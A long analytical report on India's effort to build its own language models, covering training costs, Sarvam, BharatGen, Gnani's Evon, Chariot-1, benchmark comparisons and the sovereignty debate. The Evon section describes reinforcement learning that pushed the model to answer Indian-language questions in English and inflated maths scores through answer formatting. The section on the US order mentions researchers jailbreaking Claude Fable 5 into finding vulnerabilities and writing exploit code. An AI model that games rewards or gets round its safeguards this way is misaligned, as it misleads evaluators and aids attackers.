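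When costs fall 13-fold a year, about six months of decline offsets even the 3.7-fold surcharge for Malayalam. A Malayalam service today should therefore cost no more to run than an equally capable English one did in mid-2026. The startup is still at a disadvantage against competitors who work in English, because their costs fall just as fast. With an open-weight model, it can extend the tokenizer itself, as Gnani did with NVIDIA's, though the model then needs further training to learn the new tokens. With a closed model, it has to wait for the supplier to extend the tokenizer.

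## How Indian developers are building their own models

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, launched two large language models at the summit on 18 February 2026, the day after Kant's panel. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said they were built "from scratch, with no data dependency", according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Gnani.ai instead based Evon v3.3, published in October 2026, on an open-weight NVIDIA model. It extended the model's tokenizer, then trained the model further on a mixture of English and Indian languages.

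### What the two routes need

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters, so the model has to learn grammar, facts and arithmetic from whatever text the developer can collect. That takes trillions of tokens, many more than people have written in Indian languages. A foreign model has already learned these things, so a developer who continues training it needs much less text and computing, but has to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

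Developers usually estimate the arithmetic involved as

*training computation = 6 × active parameters × tokens*

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out the correction. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many blocks of parameters, so only those active parameters count. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters and uses 10.3 billion of them for each token, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, gives 2.4 billion active parameters for Sarvam's smaller model. The token counts for both Sarvam models come from daily.dev's summary of the company's announcement.

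| Model | Route | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Computation (Evon = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnani Evon v3.3 | Further training | 3.3 billion | 1.27 trillion | 1 |
| BharatGen PARAM-1 | From scratch | 2.9 billion | 7 trillion in its first two phases | 5 |
| Sarvam 30B | From scratch | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 9 |
| Sarvam 105B | From scratch | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 29 |

Evon's row leaves out the computation NVIDIA had already spent on the base model, which is the saving that makes this route attractive.

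*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that Gnani's released model took about 53,000 chip-hours, including 35,000 for continued pretraining. Gnani mostly used 256 NVIDIA H200 processors, which could do that much work in under nine days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $160,000. If Sarvam got as much work from each chip-hour, pretraining its 105B model took about a million chip-hours, or $3 million at the same rent.

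These sums cover only the runs that succeeded. Gnani left out tests, discarded runs, side experiments and the cost of translating training text, and salaries are extra. Judging by the listed credits, the teams are fairly small. Gnani credits seven people, and the PARAM-1 report has 22 authors.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government supports this work through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion), according to Open Source For You (2026). The mission gives selected developers access to government-backed processors, so they don't have to buy or rent their own at full price. Sarvam trained on chips run by Yotta, an Indian data centre operator, with technical help from NVIDIA.

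On the estimate above, the final pretraining run for Sarvam 105B would cost about 0.3 per cent of the mission's budget. The mission could therefore pay for many models like Sarvam's, though its budget also has to cover failed experiments and other work.

The mission's output picked up in late 2026. It released two models on 4 November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), and a family of models called Chariot-1 three weeks later. Chariot's developer was among the first four teams the mission selected to build sovereign models. Strictly, a sovereign model is one that a country's own institutions can build, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. Indian developers and officials often use the term more loosely. Gnani, for example, uses it in the title of a report about a model that NVIDIA began.

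### Sarvam's models and the "no data dependency" claim

Sarvam has both adapted an existing model and trained new ones from scratch. It made its earlier model, Sarvam M, by further training Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, scored Sarvam M at 8 on its general index. The firm's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports scores of 12 and 18 for the new models. This does not prove that starting from scratch works better, since the new models are also more recent and the 105B is more than four times the size of Sarvam M.

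Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training "conducted entirely in India" on the mission's processors, with datasets the company curated itself. Curating means choosing and cleaning text, which can come from anywhere. NVIDIA lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. This appears to conflict with Kumar's claim of "no data dependency", although NVIDIA does not specify the stage at which Sarvam used the datasets.

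The amount of data also makes a mostly Indian training set unlikely. The 105B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 160 times the human-written Indian-language text in Sangraha. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists a private corpus of 2 trillion Indian-language tokens for Sarvam-1, an older and much smaller model. Even if Sarvam used all of that once for the 105B model, it would make up only a sixth of the total. The rest would have to be English, computer code, other languages or synthetic text, though an unknown part of the English may be Indian.

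Kumar's claim holds better for the parameters. Sarvam has published both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, and no foreign company can withdraw them. Sarvam still depends on NVIDIA for processors.

### BharatGen's PARAM models

BharatGen, a research project based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is more open about its data. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* describes a small Hindi and English model trained from scratch. Hindi made up 1.52 trillion of the initial 5 trillion tokens, or 30 per cent, though BharatGen repeatedly gives the share as 25 per cent.

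After this phase the model sometimes struggled to recall facts, so BharatGen trained it on another 2 trillion tokens, half in each language. A fifth of this text came from the initial set, to keep the model stable. Another 30 per cent was matching English and Hindi sentences, and the remaining half was new material such as textbooks, encyclopedias and technical manuals. Over the two phases, Hindi made up 36 per cent of the tokens. A shorter phase then taught the model to handle long documents.

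PARAM-1's English text comes from collections such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, which foreign organisations built from the web. Its Hindi text comes from scanned books, web text including Sangraha, and translations by Udaan, a government-funded Indian project. Sangraha's human-written Hindi amounts to less than 2 per cent of the Hindi text BharatGen used in the initial phase. The rest must be scanned books, translations, other web pages or repeated text, but BharatGen gives no breakdown. If much of it was translated, a good deal of the model's Hindi text was originally written in English.

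BharatGen designed a tokenizer that splits Indian words into fewer pieces than the foreign tokenizers it tested, but it trained PARAM-1 with one from NVIDIA. It also filtered out documents heavy in code and mathematics to concentrate on ordinary language. This leaves more room for Hindi in the training data but removes the material that teaches models to program and calculate, so PARAM-1 is a poor guide to what Indian developers could achieve with a general-purpose model.

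Its successor, Param-2, has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, and covers English and all 22 Eighth Schedule languages. If its private Indian-language corpus really is human-written, Param-2 comes closer than any other model here to what Kant asked for.

Training from scratch is also possible on a smaller scale. *Agaram 2.5B* describes a model built mainly for Tamil that can call external tools, such as a search program. The paper reports finding no larger public model of this kind as of late October 2026. Most open Tamil models still adapt a foreign one. For example, Tamil-LLaMA adds 16,000 Tamil tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continues its training.

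### Gnani's Evon v3.3, stage by stage

Gnani chose NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as its base because the model was already good at English, mathematics and code, and was cheap to run. Its main weakness for Gnani's purposes was how it split words in Indian languages.

A model stores a list of numbers for each token, so Gnani needed starting numbers for the 32,000 tokens it added to the vocabulary. If the old tokenizer split a Malayalam word into four pieces, Gnani gave the new token for that word the average of the four pieces' numbers. These starting numbers were decent, but they lowered the model's score from 79.0 to 71.5 on HellaSwag, an English test in which the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a passage.

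Gnani next tried to train only the new entries and freeze the rest of the model, but the score fell to 34.0, not far above the 25 that guessing would get. The training software shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, including frozen ones, and over 8,000 steps the old vocabulary entries drifted by about 4 per cent. Gnani fixed this by restoring their original values after each step.

That brought the HellaSwag score only to 50.0, because Gnani was training on Indian languages alone. A model chooses its next token by comparing scores for its whole vocabulary, and this training had taught the model to score the new tokens highly but not to score them low in English sentences. Once Gnani made English a tenth of the training text, HellaSwag returned to 79.0. The final version of this stage used about 3 billion tokens and 139 chip-hours.

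The bulk of the work was continued pretraining, in three parts.

| Part | Tokens | Indian languages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training | 974 billion | 44.8% | Learn the languages while keeping English skills |
| High-quality text | 195 billion | 11.7% | Strengthen reasoning, mathematics and code |
| Long documents | 100 billion | About 37% | Handle inputs of up to 131,072 tokens |

The 44.8 per cent applies only to the broad training. Across all three parts of the training, Indian languages made up about 39 per cent of the text. Hindi got the most, 13.6 per cent of the broad mixture, while Punjabi, Odia, Urdu and Nepali got less than half a per cent each and no new vocabulary.

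Languages that a model initially handles poorly gain the most from this kind of training. Gnani's companion paper, *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), reports a trial on 120 billion tokens. On MILU, a test made from Indian exam questions, Kannada rose from 32.8 to 47.2 and Tamil from 34.2 to 46.6. Hindi, which NVIDIA's model already handled best of the eight languages, fell from 53.1 to 51.4, and English also lost 1.7 points.

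After the full training, the MILU score had risen from 40.6 to 53.2, while the average of nine English tests had fallen from 70.6 to 68.0. The score on MMLU-Pro, an English test of harder academic questions, fell by ten points. The score on Sanskriti, which tests knowledge of Indian culture, also fell, from 84.2 to 80.9, even though the training included almost 500 billion tokens in Indian languages. This may be because much of that text was translated, because web text contains little about the topics Sanskriti covers, or because the model lost some of what it had learned in English.

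Gnani then used about 15 million examples, 64 per cent of them in English, to train the model to act as an assistant. The English examples came mainly from NVIDIA's published collections, and the Indian-language examples included translations from English. After this training, the model nearly always answered in the same script as the question.

### How reinforcement learning switched Evon to English

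The last stage was reinforcement learning on four kinds of task that a program could check: mathematics, multiple-choice questions, answers in a fixed data format, and office tasks that require the right sequence of tool calls. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared them with one another:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the other answers) ÷ standard deviation of all the rewards*

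The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In an invented example, the model answers a Marathi question four times, twice in English and twice in Marathi. Both English answers and one Marathi answer pass the check and earn a reward of 1, while the other Marathi answer fails and earns 0. Each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.67, and the failing one gets −2. The advantages add up to +1.33 for English and −1.33 for Marathi, so the model shifts a little towards English. If all four answers pass, the program discards the group because there is no difference in reward to learn from. Nothing pushes the model back towards Marathi, since a correct answer in English still earns the full reward.

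This matches what happened to Evon. None of the rewards depended on language, but English answers received rewards 0.17 higher on average, with the difference coming almost entirely from the data-format and office tasks. Gnani measured the effect with questions whose answers had to be found in a passage in an Indian language. Before reinforcement learning, Evon answered 8.7 per cent of them in English, and afterwards 91.7 per cent. Its score on the main test of this kind, which measures how closely the answer's words match the expected ones, fell from 36.5 to 17.2.

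Evon's reading comprehension probably remained intact. Among the few answers it still gave in the right script, the share that matched exactly rose from 23 to 52 per cent. Gnani takes this as evidence against a general collapse in reading but does not claim that reading improved, because those may have been the easy questions. Intact comprehension makes little difference to a user who asks in Marathi and gets an answer in English.

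Evon's reasoning scores rose sharply in the same stage. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, its score went from 48.7 to 84.8 per cent, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 38.2 to 65.0. By Gnani's calculation, more than four-fifths of the MATH gain came from formatting. An answer counts only if the model puts it in a marked box, and Evon went from boxing 2,911 answers to 4,612. The share of boxed answers that were right rose only from 86.4 to 92.2 per cent.

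Compared with a starting model of the same design, the released Evon gained 5.2 points on Gnani's combined Indian-language score and lost 1.7 on English. An unreleased version gained much more in Indian languages, 14.6 points, but lost 5.4 on English. For that version, Gnani added Indian-language tasks and a reward for answering in the script of the question, and the share of answers in English fell to 15.3 per cent. The unreleased version was worse at programming, solving 12.2 per cent of the problems in a software-repair test, compared with 22.8 per cent for the released model. Gnani changed several things at once, so it cannot attribute the whole improvement to the script reward.

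Evon depends on foreign work. NVIDIA trained the original parameters, and the model learned much of its behaviour as an assistant from NVIDIA's datasets. Gnani contributed the vocabulary, further training and a large body of Indian-language text. Because the weights are public, others can run and change Evon without asking NVIDIA. But Evon could not have been built without NVIDIA's model, so it meets only part of the strict definition of sovereign.

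### Chariot-1

Chariot Artificial Intelligence, a startup in Noida near Delhi, launched Chariot-1 on 26 November 2026. Sarvam had published models trained on the IndiaAI Mission's processors months earlier, so *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) is wrong to present Chariot-1 as the mission's first family of foundation models. Faisal also reports that Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded the company in 2026. If so, the mission may have originally selected a team that later became Chariot.

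Chariot trained its language and speech models from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The language model comes in three sizes, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The largest uses about 4 billion parameters per token, and the smallest can run on a phone. The separate speech model generates speech in English and ten Indian languages.

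The most original part is IndicShift, a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil write the sound "ka" with different characters, which an ordinary tokenizer treats as unrelated. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 letters, so a word shared by several languages can be encoded the same way, and what the model learns from Hindi can carry over to Bengali. Chariot reports that its method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokenizer. It also reports a 5 to 8 per cent improvement in Indian languages with the same amount of computation, and no loss in English or code.

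This is a sensible response to the shortage of Indian text, since it gets more out of the text that exists. But there is little evidence of how well the finished model performs. The ministry's statement, as IANS reported it, gave no scores against other language models. It also did not say what text Chariot used, so the "own data" question remains open for Chariot-1. The company made a stronger claim about its speech model in a press release, which Odisha Diary published as *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). It said the model transcribed speech better than every rival it tested in ten Indian languages.

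### Scores against foreign models

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran the broadest comparison of Indian and foreign models, testing ten open-weight models on Indian-language tasks in October 2026. The table gives some of the results, all out of 100, but the scales differ from row to row.

| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Gnani Evon | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Nemotron 3.5 Super (NVIDIA) | Qwen 3 30B (Alibaba) |
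|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.5 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.5 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 58.5 |
| Indian examinations (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 78.7 |
| Facts about India (IndicQuest) | 51.2 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 61.8 | 66.4 | 34.2 |
| Following instructions (IndicIFEval) | 82.9 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 85.0 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
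| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 2.8 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 10.8 |
| Usefulness in conversation (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 22.9 | 77.6 | 52.2 | 31.4 |

Sarvam 105B is a strong model for Indian users. It scored highest of the ten models on this translation test and on usefulness in conversation, though Gemma 4 31B translated better on two other sets of tests. Sarvam uses a third as many parameters per token as Gemma, so it should be cheaper to run on the same hardware.

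Kant's argument gets the least support from the results on Indian facts. If training on a country's own data gave a model a decisive advantage, that advantage should appear in questions about India, but Gemma and Nemotron both beat Sarvam 105B on those questions and on the Indian examinations. One plausible reason is that much of what is written about India is in English, and Google and NVIDIA can find it as easily as Sarvam can. NVIDIA had also given Nemotron the extra Indian-language training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, much as Gnani did with Evon.

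Evon's results fit Gnani's own diagnosis. It did well on MILU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but came last of the ten models in conversation, where the language of the answer matters.

These results call for some caution because NVIDIA was testing its own models alongside its competitors', and a Google model graded the conversations, which could have favoured Google's Gemma. Many of the tests are also translations from English. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translated questions that had passed automatic review and rejected 27 per cent of those they checked, so errors probably remain in the rest. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but Sarvam scored 15 points below Nemotron on Indian facts, a gap too large for these problems to explain.

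All ten models are open-weight, so the tests don't compare Indian models with the best closed ones. Sarvam's choice of rivals gives a rough idea of how they compare. In early 2026 it compared the 105B model with DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were both about a year old. According to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model, Claims Google-Level Performance*, it compared a new version in November with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheap, fast models. Sarvam is competing for customers who want a good model at a low price, and software companies that need the best available model will still have to buy abroad.

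The November version, Sarvam-105B-1711, came out after the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tests. Sarvam reports that the model's average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 in February to 73.9, and its Indian-language score from 30.1 to 79.1. The model's documentation says that these are internal results and that nobody outside the company has audited the model in a bank, call centre or government office.

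### Who uses them

Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Chariot do not appear to have published user numbers or revenue for their models. Sarvam uses its models in Samvaad, a voice assistant, and Indus Cowork, an office product. It sells mainly to banks, government departments and other organisations that want to keep control of their data.

The November release suits such customers because they can run it themselves on one graphics card. Its 105 billion parameters would take up 52.5 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The file is 65 gigabytes, probably because some parts are stored at higher precision, and it fits on an NVIDIA card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

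Sarvam has also cut the price for developers who use its servers from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Output alone costs ₹25 per million tokens, so a 300-word Hindi answer costs about 2 paise, even with a generous allowance of 900 tokens. If Sarvam can afford to keep its price this low, other suppliers will find it harder to charge Indian developers high prices for ordinary work. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company wants to offer a model of more than a trillion parameters at a fifth of foreign rivals' prices.

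Sarvam has yet to show that it can turn its research into a sustainable business, which Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) described as the company's bigger test. In November it hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, who used to run Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Sarvam also has a new service for running other developers' open-weight models, which suggests that its customers want models besides Sarvam's own. Critics called the service a retreat from the company's founding purpose. Kumar replied that running models for customers does not conflict with Sarvam training its own, and promised more releases within two weeks.

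Without a popular chatbot, Indian developers also lack the conversations they would need to "refine" their models in Kant's sense. Sarvam's best customers are institutions that choose it partly to keep their data private, so it may not be allowed to train on that data.

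## Whether India should build its own models

Indian developers can train cheap, competent models, but none that rival the best American ones. Kant made his fullest case for continuing to build models in a speech on 3 December 2025. According to IANS, he repeated the three reasons from his October article: a domestic industry, models suited to India's languages, and national security. He added that the models should suit public services too. In October his security concern was knowing where a model's training data came from, but by December it was having secure computing infrastructure inside India, because public services were coming to depend on AI.

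Kant also argued that a late start need not matter, since Google overtook earlier search engines. The comparison is loose, because Google won mainly by ranking pages better, while a latecomer to large models also has to obtain processors.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, makes a similar case in stronger language. *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported his warning on 31 October, and he repeated it at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to exporting cotton and importing cloth under colonial rule.

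Raghavan sells the alternative he recommends. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam opened its Token Factory to developers and companies on the day of the Bengaluru speech. The service runs Indian and foreign models on processors in India, so customers can use a foreign model without sending their data abroad, which avoids much of what Raghavan warned about.

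### What each reason requires

"Building our own" can mean training a frontier model to compete with the best in the world, or training a smaller one like Sarvam's. An Indian organisation can also get many of the benefits by downloading a foreign open-weight model and running it on its own machines.

| Aim | Is a downloaded foreign model enough? | What an Indian-built model would add |
|---|---|---|
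| Selling AI applications | Yes, for most customers | Little |
| Learning to train models | No | The practice itself, even at Sarvam's scale |
| Indian languages and public services | Mostly, after further training | Better coverage of languages that foreign developers neglect |
| Services that nobody abroad can switch off | Yes | New versions if foreign developers stop publishing theirs |
| Knowing what a model learned from | Rarely | A full record of the training data, if the developer keeps one |
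| Defence against the most capable attackers | Only in part | Little, unless it is a frontier model |

The industrial argument depends on which industry Kant had in mind. A company that sells software to hospitals can build on whichever model is good and cheap. An industry that makes models needs engineers who have trained them, and engineers can learn a good deal from training runs that cost a few million dollars. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that Krutrim has moved from building models to selling cloud computing. This suggests that making models is a hard business in India, but one company's change of plan is weak evidence about a whole industry.

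S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, made the language argument in April 2026, asking for models "sensitive to linguistic and cultural concerns in India", according to NDTV. The test results for Indian models support him only in part. Sarvam's 105B model was the most useful in conversation, but open-weight models from Google and NVIDIA scored higher on knowledge of India. A state government that wants an assistant for ration cards could download one of these, train it further on local speech and supply the current rules with each question. Languages with very little written text, such as Dogri, first need more text, whoever trains the model.

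One national security concern, raised by Krishnan, is that "somebody else holds the kill switch". Running a downloaded model on Indian machines removes that danger. It offers less protection against hidden malicious behaviour, which worried Kant in October 2025, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. An Indian model would offer more protection only if its developer knew where all its training text came from, which is hard to establish when foreign models generated or translated much of it.

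Cyber defence is the best reason to want a frontier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, a model for trusted security partners, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If an attacker uses a model of that quality against an Indian power grid, the defenders will want one that is equally good at programming, even if a weaker model is fluent in Marathi. Raghavan seems to accept this, since he said Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model was for coding, cybersecurity and other work that small models can't do.

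### The case for leading in uses

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, thinks India should become the world's "use-case capital" and leave large models to global companies. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasted this view with Raghavan's. Nilekani explained his reasoning at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in New Delhi. He said models are becoming commodities, buyers have plenty of choice and putting AI to use matters more than owning a model, according to *The Wrong Scale*, a critical blog post on thompsongeorge.pages.dev.

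If several suppliers sell nearly the same thing, none can charge much or dictate terms, and most of the value goes to whoever makes the product useful. India has done this before with Aadhaar and UPI. Falling prices and the spread of open-weight models support Nilekani's view, at least for ordinary tasks. A country that works on crop advice or tuberculosis screening would also see results sooner than one that spends years catching up on models.

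The blogger, a product consultant, switches between Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code to suit the job, but thinks this approach is sensible only for a person, not for a country. The objection has some force, because a health ministry that changes models has to retest every service it has built, while a consultant can switch in an afternoon. Having many suppliers also protects a country less than it appears to if most of them answer to the same two governments.

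Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the think tank Kant used to run, said in the podcast *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026) that India has to do frontier research and spread AI through the population at the same time. Otherwise, she argued, someone else will turn Indian data into intelligence and India will "buy back the intelligence", with no guarantee that the supply will continue. Her point about buying back intelligence made from Indian data is almost exactly Kant's complaint. Ghosh did not say in the interview how India should divide a limited budget between frontier research and spreading AI.

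### Money and chips

The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is very small by the standards of the leading companies. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) compared it with the spending of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which made $91 billion of capital investments in 2025. At that rate, Alphabet spends as much as the mission's entire budget in less than five days. Alphabet's figure covers far more than training models, but a company needs much of the same equipment to train models and to serve them to users.

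Kant gave some of the best evidence against a frontier attempt in the same December speech. He said that OpenAI and NVIDIA planned 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly five million of the latest processors, while India had about 30,000. That is a ratio of 167 to 1. He was comparing planned processors with ones already in place, and India's total has grown since. The Next Web reported about 38,000 in the IndiaAI Mission by June 2026, and Singh and colleagues give a government target of 100,000 by the end of the year, which would still leave a ratio of 50 to 1.

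Electricity is short too. Singh and colleagues estimate that India's data centres had a total capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, and they expect 9 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI and NVIDIA's plan alone is for more than 9 gigawatts.

Still, 30,000 chips are plenty for models of Sarvam's size. In 100 days of continuous work they provide

*30,000 chips × 24 hours × 100 days = 72 million chip-hours*

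which is about 70 times the estimate for pretraining Sarvam 105B. Five million chips of the same speed would do that much work in about 14 hours. India can therefore afford to train many mid-sized models, or make one much larger attempt if the government takes the chips away from everyone else who uses them. It cannot keep up with companies that repeat such runs every few months.

The finance ministry's economists drew a similar conclusion in January 2026. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in their annual review of the economy (Economic Survey 2025-26), warns that closing the gap in frontier models would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs". It recommends small models for particular jobs, which can run on phones and ordinary computers.

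To support this advice, the economists simulated data centre operators over ten years. An operator can expand only when it has finance, a power connection and processors, and a shortage of any one delays the others.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Indian demand grows 24% a year | Finance at first, then processors |
| High foreign demand | Foreign demand grows almost twice as fast as in the baseline | Finance for much longer, then processors |
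| Easy finance | Indian demand grows 32% a year and investors accept lower returns | Processors for most of the period |

In the simulation, easier funding moved operators into the queue for chips sooner but did not shorten the queue. This result depends partly on the economists' assumptions that deliveries take a minimum time and that chance plays some part in who gets processors. They call the simulation a stress test, not a forecast, but it does show a weakness in any plan that consists mainly of a larger subsidy.

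The chapter's examples of useful AI include breast cancer screening with thermal cameras, detection of water leaks in Bengaluru and landslide alerts in the Himalayas. These are good uses of AI, but small specialised systems like these can't do a chatbot's job, such as explaining a loan agreement in Bhojpuri. India would still need a general language model for that, whether Indian or foreign.

The economists share many of Kant's concerns but disagree with the most expensive version of what he proposes. They expect a few countries to shape the technology's "cultural leanings, and pricing" while most others only use it, and they warn that relying on foreign companies could narrow India's diplomatic choices. In a footnote, they add that India's current work on frontier models will produce knowledge that helps the smaller projects.

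### Bargaining power instead of self-sufficiency

In his essay in the Carnegie India collection, Konark Bhandari suggests that India make foreign suppliers need it. India would find a bottleneck in the AI hardware supply chain and become good enough at that step that other countries could not easily do without Indian firms.

His main candidate is the assembly, testing and packaging of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside AI processors. This is less demanding than making the most advanced AI chips, and Bhandari expects demand for CPUs to rise as companies use more of their computing to run models than to train them. India already has a growing chip-packaging industry and assembles many of Apple's phones. Bhandari wants the government to track demand for chips, circuit boards, cooling systems and transformers in detail to see which parts India could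 supply.

The plan would earn export income even if it produced no leverage. Leverage is harder to get, because customers can move packaging work to another country unless India does a large share of it or does it unusually well. Bhandari himself notes that India plays only a limited part in global supply chains. Packaging CPUs also wouldn't give an Indian hospital a model to use if its American one stopped working, so his plan would take years to protect anyone from a sudden loss of access.

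Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree and recommends "managed interdependence" for most countries. Her main example is a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates agreed during the New Delhi summit to set up in India. The Emirates will pay for it and Indian rules will govern the data, but American companies will supply the chips, so India will still depend on American hardware.

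### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The argument about dependence became much less hypothetical on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

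Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

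Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The US government had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies resume using Mythos 5 in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. The risk extends beyond Anthropic, as Washington had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

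India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's biggest software companies, had announced a deal to bring Claude to 50,000 of its employees. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (roughly $5 billion) a year, about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. The Next Web wrote that the fund would quadruple annual spending, but the Mission's budget covers five years. One year of the fund would still be about a twentieth of what Alphabet invested in 2025.

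Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed argued that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital.

The withdrawal is strong evidence that India depends on decisions made in Washington. It is no evidence either way on whether Indian data improved the models, because the order treated every foreign country alike. Britain lost access too, and so would a country that had never sent Anthropic a message. The withdrawal also doesn't test Kant's price forecast, because the government acted over cybersecurity and made no commercial demand, and customers could not buy Fable 5 at any price. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in its subscriptions only until 7 July and then charged extra for it, but that was the company's own pricing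 decision.

The practical damage was probably modest. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, so an Indian company could have relied on them for three days at most, and all the older Claude models kept working. A longer ban that also covered the older models would have been far more disruptive. India had already seen a foreign supplier cut off an important customer in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian shareholders, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner.

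Kant's December proposal that foreign models run on computers in India would not have helped. The order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic would have had to obey it in Mumbai as it did in Virginia. An open-weight model already on Indian servers would have kept running, whichever country it came from. India had no domestic model as good as Fable 5, but most users did not need one that good.

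The June order is a good reason to keep a tested substitute ready, but a weaker reason to train that substitute from scratch. The case for training models in India becomes stronger if foreign developers stop publishing their best weights, because India would then be left with ageing models and too few people who know how to make new ones. Processors remain a weak point either way, because Washington can stop the sale of more chips to India, though it cannot easily switch off those already there.

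Some Indian writers now define sovereignty roughly this way. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, a November column, argues that India need not win the race to build models but must become a country that nobody can switch off. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, puts usefulness ahead of having the most advanced model and calls for independent evaluation and for managing dependence deliberately.

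### How Kant's position moved

The order gave Kant his strongest argument yet for building Indian models, but he emphasised this less in the months that followed. In July 2026 Open Magazine reported that he no longer saw India's future in producing the largest language model. He said India could not lead in everything and had to be "a champion of some nodes", meaning certain parts of the AI supply chain. He listed India's strengths as AI talent, abundant data, public policy and data centres running on renewable power.

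Kant went further on 21 August, when he acknowledged, according to Business Today, that the contest in large language models might already be over, with the United States and China as the main competitors. He said India still had an opportunity in applications and should aim for those, in farming, education, health, nutrition and manufacturing. This is close to Nilekani's position, and to Kant's own in October 2024, when he preferred using AI for human development to creating language models.

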